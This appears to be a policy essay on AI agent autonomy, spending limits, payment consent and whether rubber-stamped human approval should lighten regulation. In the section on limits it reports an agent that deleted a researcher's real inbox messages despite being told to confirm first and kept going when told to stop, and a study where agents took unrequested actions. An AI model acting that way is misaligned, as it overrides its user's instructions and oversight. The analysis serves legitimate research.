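Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is and which tools it has. An agent that can only use a calculator might run all day unsupervised, while one with access to a company's bank account might have to ask before every payment. The shop could therefore make its agent safer by requiring approval before the agent closes an account, or by removing the tool that closes accounts.

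Other scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, including one by Morris and colleagues (2023) that links autonomy more closely to capability. On that scale, the AI is the consultant and helps when a person calls on it, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale the person is the consultant and the agent leads. A contract that permitted an agent to work "at consultant level" could refer to either arrangement.

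None of the five levels matches the legal line exactly. At the pay step, the refund agent is at level 4 because it pays small refunds alone and asks about large ones, so that level includes both autonomous execution and decision support. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates them. At its level A2, an agent can take a consequential action only after a person or an equivalent outside check has approved it. At A3, it acts by itself within set limits. At A4, it can also pass some of its authority to other agents, which the older scales did not cover.

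Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. This would suit products with a mode switch, because the certificate could limit which modes a user can select. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed, which for some products might be every few weeks. The levels are also an imperfect guide to risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can do something dangerous after a simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs no approval.

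### Limits on what an agent may do

A regulator could instead restrict the authority that an agent receives, whatever mode it is in. For the refund agent, the limits might be:

- **Spending:** €200 per refund, one refund per order, and €5,000 a day in total.
- **Reversible actions:** the agent can freeze an account for two days, but only an employee can close it.
- **Logs:** the payment system records each refund and the evidence for it.
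- **Revocation:** a manager can withdraw the agent's authority at once, after which the payment system rejects its orders.

Many users would welcome such limits. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. But only 20 per cent of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

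Something other than the agent has to enforce the limits, as with the hard blocks on trading algorithms. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

A reversible action can still do harm. If the shop freezes a market trader's account for two days, the trader may lose a weekend's sales. The Dutch data protection authority treated Uber's temporary suspensions of drivers as decisions in their own right.

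Limits also have to settle in advance some decisions about what an agent may do. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had requested. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of the unrequested ones. Another group, who first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private information, blocked only about 40 per cent.

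The second group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. When asked, about 60 per cent agreed to $12 of travel insurance, and the same share agreed to a $25 airport lounge pass. They felt no less in control than the people who had set no rules. They were also more lenient, and the experiment does not explain why.

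### Payments on a standing consent

Payment law already deals with authority that a customer gives in advance. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires the payer's consent for a payment. Taylor Wessing's *Agentic AI in payments* (2026) explains that a customer's contract with her bank can generally let her consent to a series of payments.

For many online payments, the bank must also check that the customer is the one making the payment. This check, called *strong customer authentication*, requires two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers these rules poorly suited to agents because lawmakers designed them for payments that people start themselves.

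One solution is for the customer to prove her identity once, when she sets up the agent. The agent then decides what to buy and starts each payment, as Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* describes. She might also list trusted shops where payments need no further authentication. Whether this arrangement satisfies the rules will depend on its details.

The legal question then becomes what the customer authorised rather than who clicked. Suppose she lets an agent spend up to €150 on a winter coat, and it buys a €140 raincoat. If her consent covers any purchase up to €150 at that shop, the payment is authorised, and her complaint is about the agent. If it covers only winter coats, she can argue that the payment was unauthorised, in which case the bank would normally have to refund her. But the bank may see only the amount and the name of the shop. The law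 firm Freshfields (2026) notes that payment companies must work out whether they can check an agent's payments against the payer's instructions. Another firm, Ashurst, finds it unclear who bears the loss when an agent exceeds or misreads its instructions.

In July 2026 HM Treasury asked whether the British rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to the law firm Linklaters. The Treasury also suggested that companies that start payments on a customer's behalf could be given the right to lodge a mandate with the customer's bank for a series of payments. Such a mandate could define the agent's authority in a form the bank can enforce, at least for amounts, dates and payees. Limits on what the agent may buy, such as "winter coats only", would be harder to include.

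### Small acts that add up

Many small acts, each within the agent's authority, can add up to a large one. If fraudsters send the shop 500 false claims for €199 in one night, the agent could pay out €99,500 without any claim reaching an employee. A daily limit of €5,000 would stop the agent after 25 payments, but honest customers would then have to wait until the next day.

A total works for money because euros can be added, but other permissions have no common unit. A customer-service agent might have permission to change the email address on an account, reset a password and resend an order confirmation. Each action is routine, but an impostor who gets the agent to do all three could take over a customer's account and learn where she lives. To prevent this, the shop would have to foresee the combination and forbid it, or have someone examine whole sequences of actions.

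Records of single actions can hide what a sequence of actions achieves. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions in its study were irreversible, but it had to analyse each action separately and could not reconstruct their combined effect.

Delegation also makes total limits harder to enforce. If the refund agent divides a backlog among ten other agents and each receives its own €5,000 limit, the shop could lose €50,000 in a day. The European Commission's draft guidelines already assess linked agents by their combined purpose. Similarly, the shop's payment system would need to count all ten agents' refunds against one limit.

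## Does rubber-stamping erase the line? The argument premise by premise

If an employee pays every refund an AI agent prepares without reading any of them, it is hard to see what her click adds. The same doubt applies to an official who signs letters unread, or an analyst who approves a target in 20 seconds. Written out in full, the doubt becomes an argument with four premises:

1. The law asks less of advisory systems because a person checks them.
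2. A person who approves recommendations without independent judgement is not a check.
3. Such approval is common and predictable where organisations use these systems.
4. Regulators cannot reliably tell it from real review.

Therefore, formal human approval should not lighten the rules.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, because if regulators could recognise real review, the law could keep lighter rules for organisations that carry it out and withdraw them from the rest. The conclusion also concerns only *formal* approval, so someone could accept it and still want to reward organisations that have shown their review is real.

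Among scholars, Green (2021) comes closest to making the whole argument, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of the three approaches requires, and that the policies make flawed software look safe to adopt.

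### Is checking the reason for lighter rules?

Lawmakers may want a person to approve decisions for reasons other than catching mistakes. Crootof and colleagues point out that the different roles a person can play require different abilities. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions to the people affected must understand how the software reached them, but does not need the power to change them. An unread signature does little for most of these roles:

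| Role | What the person needs | What an unread signature provides |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Evidence, time and the power to change the result | Nothing |
| Giving reasons | An understanding of the decision | Reasons made up afterwards |
| Respecting dignity | Real attention to the person affected, on most accounts | The appearance of attention |
| Being accountable | Enough control to deserve the blame | Someone to blame |
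| Slowing decisions down | Time | A short delay |

The delay has a small benefit. At 1.2 seconds per claim, the average in Cigna's internal records, a doctor could deny 3,000 claims an hour, compared with 12 at five minutes per claim. A lawmaker who only wants to limit speed could cap the number of denials per day, as trading rules cap repeated orders, without pretending that anyone has considered each claim.

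Several recent defences of human decision-making rest on dignity. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, leaving the decision to a machine can be unjust even if human experts agree with the result, because respect for the person requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision. Lefley, in *AI in the Courtroom*, asks whether the right to a fair trial includes a right to a human judge, and argues that human dignity includes protection from dehumanisation. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* describes freedom from important automated decisions as a new or emerging human right, already present in some European and African agreements.

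On this view the first premise is incomplete, because a defendant could object to being sentenced by software even if it never made a mistake. But rubber-stamping is also wrong on this view, because a judge who signs the software's sentence without reading it has hardly taken responsibility for the decision. The argument is also strongest for decisions about life and liberty, and it would be hard to extend to a €60 refund.

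*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives a broader reason that also applies to benefit claims. An office might classify every claim correctly and still give claimants no meaningful way to challenge the rule it applied. Human review is valuable here because it shows who has authority and makes decisions open to revision. An official who signs a file without reading it can only answer a claimant's objection by repeating what the software produced.

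A person who only appears to decide can leave claimants worse off than an openly automated system would. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes having a human in the loop from appearing to have one. It uses the term *skeuomorphic humanity* for systems in which a person seems to decide but does not. (A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older object, like the shutter sound on a phone camera.) The paper's example is a clerk at a vehicle licensing office who turns someone away over a technicality. The applicant may think a good enough reason could persuade the clerk, but the clerk has no authority to make exceptions.

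Brennan-Marquez and colleagues identify two harms. The applicant wastes her effort on someone who cannot help, and the public cannot properly debate whether to automate a decision if it doesn't know the decision is already automated. They accept that the appearance of human involvement can have value in itself. For instance, many people would want a doctor to deliver a grave prognosis, even if software had made it. But that is a reason to have a person deliver the news, not to regulate the software more lightly.

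### Accountability, or someone to blame

A signature might still make someone answerable for the result, but it can also put the blame on a person who had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology.

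One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but the plant's designers had given them misleading information, and its managers had ignored repeated problems with the filter that set off the accident.

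Elish sees a similar pattern in the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The safety driver may have been looking at her phone, so she was not necessarily blameless. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, which was to watch a car that usually drives itself and take over at a moment's notice.

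Government agencies can shift blame in the same way. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although the chief and the suppliers had chosen to use the system. Green notes that the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

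This doesn't happen after every failure. Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could tell it had malfunctioned only when patients reported pain, and investigators had traced the fault to the software before most people heard about it. Wrong benefit decisions also tend to emerge slowly, so officials may escape the quick blame that follows a crash. Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, but Crootof and colleagues find that the law can create the same incentive. If liability falls on the person who approves a decision, the software's designers benefit from having such a person even if she cannot affect the result.

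The first premise is therefore too narrow, because checking is only one reason to involve a person. The other reasons do little to defend signing a decision without reading it, since they mostly depend on real involvement too. The argument still works if its first premise says that the law is less strict because a person checks the decision, explains it and can fairly be held responsible for it.

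### Is someone who defers still a check?

A reviewer who agrees with the software every time may be acting sensibly, if it is right more often than she is.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) accepts that people should often defer to a more reliable system, but argues that they should still look for reasons not to defer in a particular case, such as evidence that the system has made a mistake or is working outside its domain. An official might usually accept the software's calculation of a claimant's income, but stop when she sees that the claimant was paid in a foreign currency and the software has treated the figure as euros. She may approve thousands of letters between such cases, so her agreement rate would look like a rubber-stamper's even though her review could have changed each result.

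The second premise is still true, because it concerns only people who approve without such a judgement. The objection shows how easily someone could apply the premise to the wrong people.

Even a quick glance might stop the worst errors. Suppose software drafts 10,000 letters, of which 400 are wrong, and ten of those are absurd, such as a demand that a pensioner repay €2 million. An official who spends five seconds on each letter could stop those ten, and prevent a good deal of distress, in only about 14 hours.

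But the other 390 wrong letters still go out, so an official's veto of absurd letters is a poor reason to treat every letter as one that a person has considered. The office could also have the software hold back any demand above €50,000, and the software would not miss any through fatigue. The official can notice problems that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as a letter addressed to a child, so an office could use both the limit and her review.

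Deference also makes more sense for predictions than for decisions. A court might have good reason to trust a model's estimate that a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of being arrested again. Whether that justifies keeping him in jail before trial depends on other things, such as what would happen to his job and his children. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be put into numbers, which changes the nature of the decision, and that human and machine decision-making are hard to combine. Green cites experiments that support this concern. Judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a risk score in simulated cases. A judge can therefore reach her own conclusion even though the software has influenced how much weight she gives to risk.

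Green also doubts that independent judgement is much of a safeguard. Judges in several parts of the United States often override a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, which has led to more people in jail. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. These judges are not rubber-stamping, but if their overrides make decisions worse, a law that relaxes its rules because someone exercises judgement may be relying on a weak safeguard.

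This extends the argument beyond its original conclusion. Anyone who wants lighter rules for advisory software needs to show that the reviewer thinks for herself and that this makes the decisions better, or at least fairer or easier to challenge.

### Is rubber-stamping common and predictable?

The experiments and records do not support a general claim that people approve whatever software recommends. Students in a flight simulator followed most of the wrong instructions they received, and most testers of a coding agent approved an obviously dangerous command. But clinicians caught about three-quarters of a computer's heart-rhythm errors, and radiologists gave too little weight to a real AI system's output.

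Evidence from public agencies is just as mixed. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were, according to research Green cites. Staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect did better. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they could consider other information and override mistaken risk scores, which improved results. The institute adds that this is easier for people who have already learned to make such decisions without software. An office would lose that advantage as it replaced those people with staff hired after the software arrived.

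*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure seems to support the premise, but it is a share of their errors, not of all their decisions. If a clinician made ten errors in 100 cases, automation bias would account for four or five of those errors.

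It is therefore too strong to say that rubber-stamping is common in general, but easier to defend the claim that it is predictable. People review badly when they have too many cases, cannot see the evidence or suffer for disagreeing. An organisation usually knows in advance whether it is creating these conditions.

It may also have a financial reason to create them. Suppose an official needs 15 minutes to decide a claim from scratch, or 2,500 hours for 10,000 claims. If she instead spends five minutes checking a software recommendation for each claim, the office saves about 1,670 hours. If she spends 20 seconds, it saves about 2,440. Careless review increases the saving by almost half, so an office that bought the software to cut costs will be tempted to allow it.

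Process design can remove at least some of this temptation. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests an arrangement in which a person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If not, a second person decides. Across six datasets, this did better than decisions by people alone and cost less than the all-human alternatives. The first person cannot rubber-stamp the AI's recommendation because she hasn't seen it, and at least one person has approved every final decision.

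However, the cost comparison is with human decision-making. An office that already has people glance at recommendations would have to pay for a full human judgement in every case. The tie-breaker could also still defer to the AI if she knew which answer came from the software.

### Can regulators tell the difference?

An inspector can measure real review using time logs and cases with planted errors, but in practice she may never get the chance.

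Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be *able* to override the system, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that a regulator is no better placed than a customer to verify that ability. The duty will not apply to most high-risk systems until December 2027, so if anything settles before then whether a human fallback is real, it will be contracts, according to the paper. The European Commission has also dropped a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have adjusted court procedure to the difficulty of proving claims that involve AI.

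Litigation can uncover rubber-stamping, but it is slow, and someone has to suspect a problem before suing. The lawsuit over Cigna's bulk denials began in 2023 and is not due for trial until November 2027. *Humanwashing* (2026), an essay on the use of a "human in the loop" as reassurance, asks what people will know about decisions that fall outside the GDPR's protection because a human took part. Like the Uber driver whom the company had interviewed, a claimant might then be unable to get the information she needs to dispute the decision.

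Written reasons would give inspectors something to examine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Requiring reasons only for disagreement would discourage reviewers from disagreeing. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) says that requiring reasons is probably the strongest safeguard, but that researchers still need to find out which kinds of record improve decisions. A reviewer could still rubber-stamp by pasting the same sentence into every file, or by having a language model write a different one for each.

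*Unequal Uncertainty* also describes an arrangement that could mislead an inspector. Software flags low-confidence cases for staff to check more carefully, while the rest may get only routine approval. Suppose an office flags 1,000 claims out of 10,000. If staff spend 20 minutes on each flagged claim and five seconds on each of the others, the average is just over two minutes, although no claim gets close to that amount of time. The test in the UK's new law is whether human involvement was meaningful, but the law does not yet define the term, so the office could argue that the process as a whole qualifies. An inspector would need to examine the 9,000 unflagged claims separately.

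Logs also come too late for medical software and for the AI Act's high-risk list, because the maker has to classify its product before any customer uses it. Regulators could ask for tests with typical users instead. Green proposes something like this for government. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and support any plan for human oversight with experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. It would then have to publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. None of the policies he surveyed required such tests before deployment.

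According to Crootof and colleagues, American railway rules already require designers of certain train control systems to account for an operator's limited memory and ability to process information, and to keep the operator aware of what the system is doing. But these rules cover a small number of very dangerous systems, and a regulator could hardly supervise every benefits office and human resources department as closely.

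More accurately, then, the fourth premise is that regulators cannot recognise real review unless the organisation keeps and shares the evidence. This supports the narrower conclusion that human approval should not lighten the rules *by default*, though an organisation that can show its reviewers catch errors might earn some relief. The organisation has the screens, logs and staff records, so it is reasonable to make it prove its case, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber.

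### How well each legal test withstands rubber-stamping

Some existing rules already limit the problem of rubber-stamping. Each can be assessed by whether an unread approval is enough to get lighter treatment and, if it is, what protection remains.

| Test | Is an unread approval enough for lighter treatment? | What protection remains |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and influence on decisions (EU AI Act) | No | High-risk duties, including human oversight |
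| Meaningful human involvement (GDPR guidance, UK and California) | No, if someone discovers it | Limits or safeguards for automated decisions |
| Actual reliance on a score (SCHUFA) | No, and it is evidence of reliance | The GDPR's limits, applied to the scoring agency |
| Reviewability (US medical software) | Yes | Doctors' professional duties and malpractice law |
| Client's confirmation (EU investment services) | Yes | The firm's duty to check suitability |
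| Who sets the terms of an order (EU algorithmic trading) | No | Testing, hard limits and monitoring |
| Who selects the target (US military directive) | Yes | Testing and legal review of the weapon, but not necessarily of the targeting software |

Tests of **purpose**, like the AI Act's, hold up best because they ignore human approval. The algorithmic trading rules have the same strength, on the European regulator's reading. Rubber-stamping can still weaken the AI Act later, when an office claims to have met its oversight duty. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person's mere presence in the decision process does not satisfy that duty, because Article 14 requires effective oversight.

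Tests of actual reliance become stricter when people rubber-stamp an AI's output. The more automatically a bank follows a credit score, the clearer it is that the score was the real decision. But these tests can also catch careful reviewers who nearly always agree with the score.

The test of meaningful involvement fits the problem most closely because it depends on evidence of what the reviewer did. But the test is only as reliable as that evidence. Green warns that a company might add a token reviewer to avoid the rules, and a company that does so may never get caught.

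Tests of **reviewability** are much easier to satisfy without any review, because they depend on whether doctors could check the advice. The FDA's stricter approach to urgent decisions helps, but not when doctors are too busy. Of the tests in the table, reviewability fits the original argument best, because Congress relaxed the rules expecting a professional to review the advice.

Tests of **who selects or executes** differ more in their consequences than in their logic. Software stays under lighter regulation when an investor confirms every trade without reading it, or when an analyst approves every target without checking it. The investor's adviser must still make sure the trades suit her. But the targeting software can fall outside the weapons directive altogether, and a mistake may kill someone. A formal test is tolerable when another duty protects the same person, but dangerous when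 the approval is the main protection.

The table also shows why the order of events is a poor guide to safety. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* observes that a person who really monitors an autonomous system may provide better oversight than one who approves each decision with little scrutiny. An official who reads all six letters and has an hour to stop each one protects claimants better than a colleague who must sign 500. Most of the laws above would still class the first official's arrangement as more automated.

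### What it would cost to drop the line

If formal approval proves so little, lawmakers could regulate advice and action alike. That would remove the incentive to hire token reviewers, but it would also bring many harmless tools under demanding rules. A program that shows a doctor the current guideline for back pain could need the same clearance as one that prescribes drugs for it. A small developer might withdraw the program, leaving the doctor to rely on memory.

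The AI Act offers a possible way to limit this. It doesn't relax its rules when a human gives approval, but its main duties apply only to listed uses, and it exempts minor tasks. A law can therefore disregard human approval without regulating every spelling checker, as long as it has some other measure of what is at stake. Such a list takes work to draw up and will always include some harmless products and miss some dangerous ones.

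Applying the same rules with or without human reviewers would also give organisations that review decisions properly one less reason to pay for that review. At €30 an hour, the 833 hours needed to check 10,000 recommendations carefully would cost roughly €25,000. Organisations might keep reviewers anyway to avoid appeals and bad publicity, but those pressures are weak when few people appeal. Michigan's experience suggests that dropping reviewers could lead to more errors, since its fully automated fraud findings were wrong even more often than those a person had reviewed.

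Making review a duty would restore the reason to keep people involved, at the risk of producing more token reviewers. Green would therefore not require a person everywhere. His proposal depends on how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | People only |
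| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |

A fixed fine for a late tax return needs little discretion, so an accurate program could issue it without a signature. The letter could tell the taxpayer that software had issued the fine and give her the name of someone with the power to cancel it. Deciding whether a family should lose its housing benefit needs much more discretion. An official should make that decision, and the office should use software only if it has evidence that the official decides better with it.
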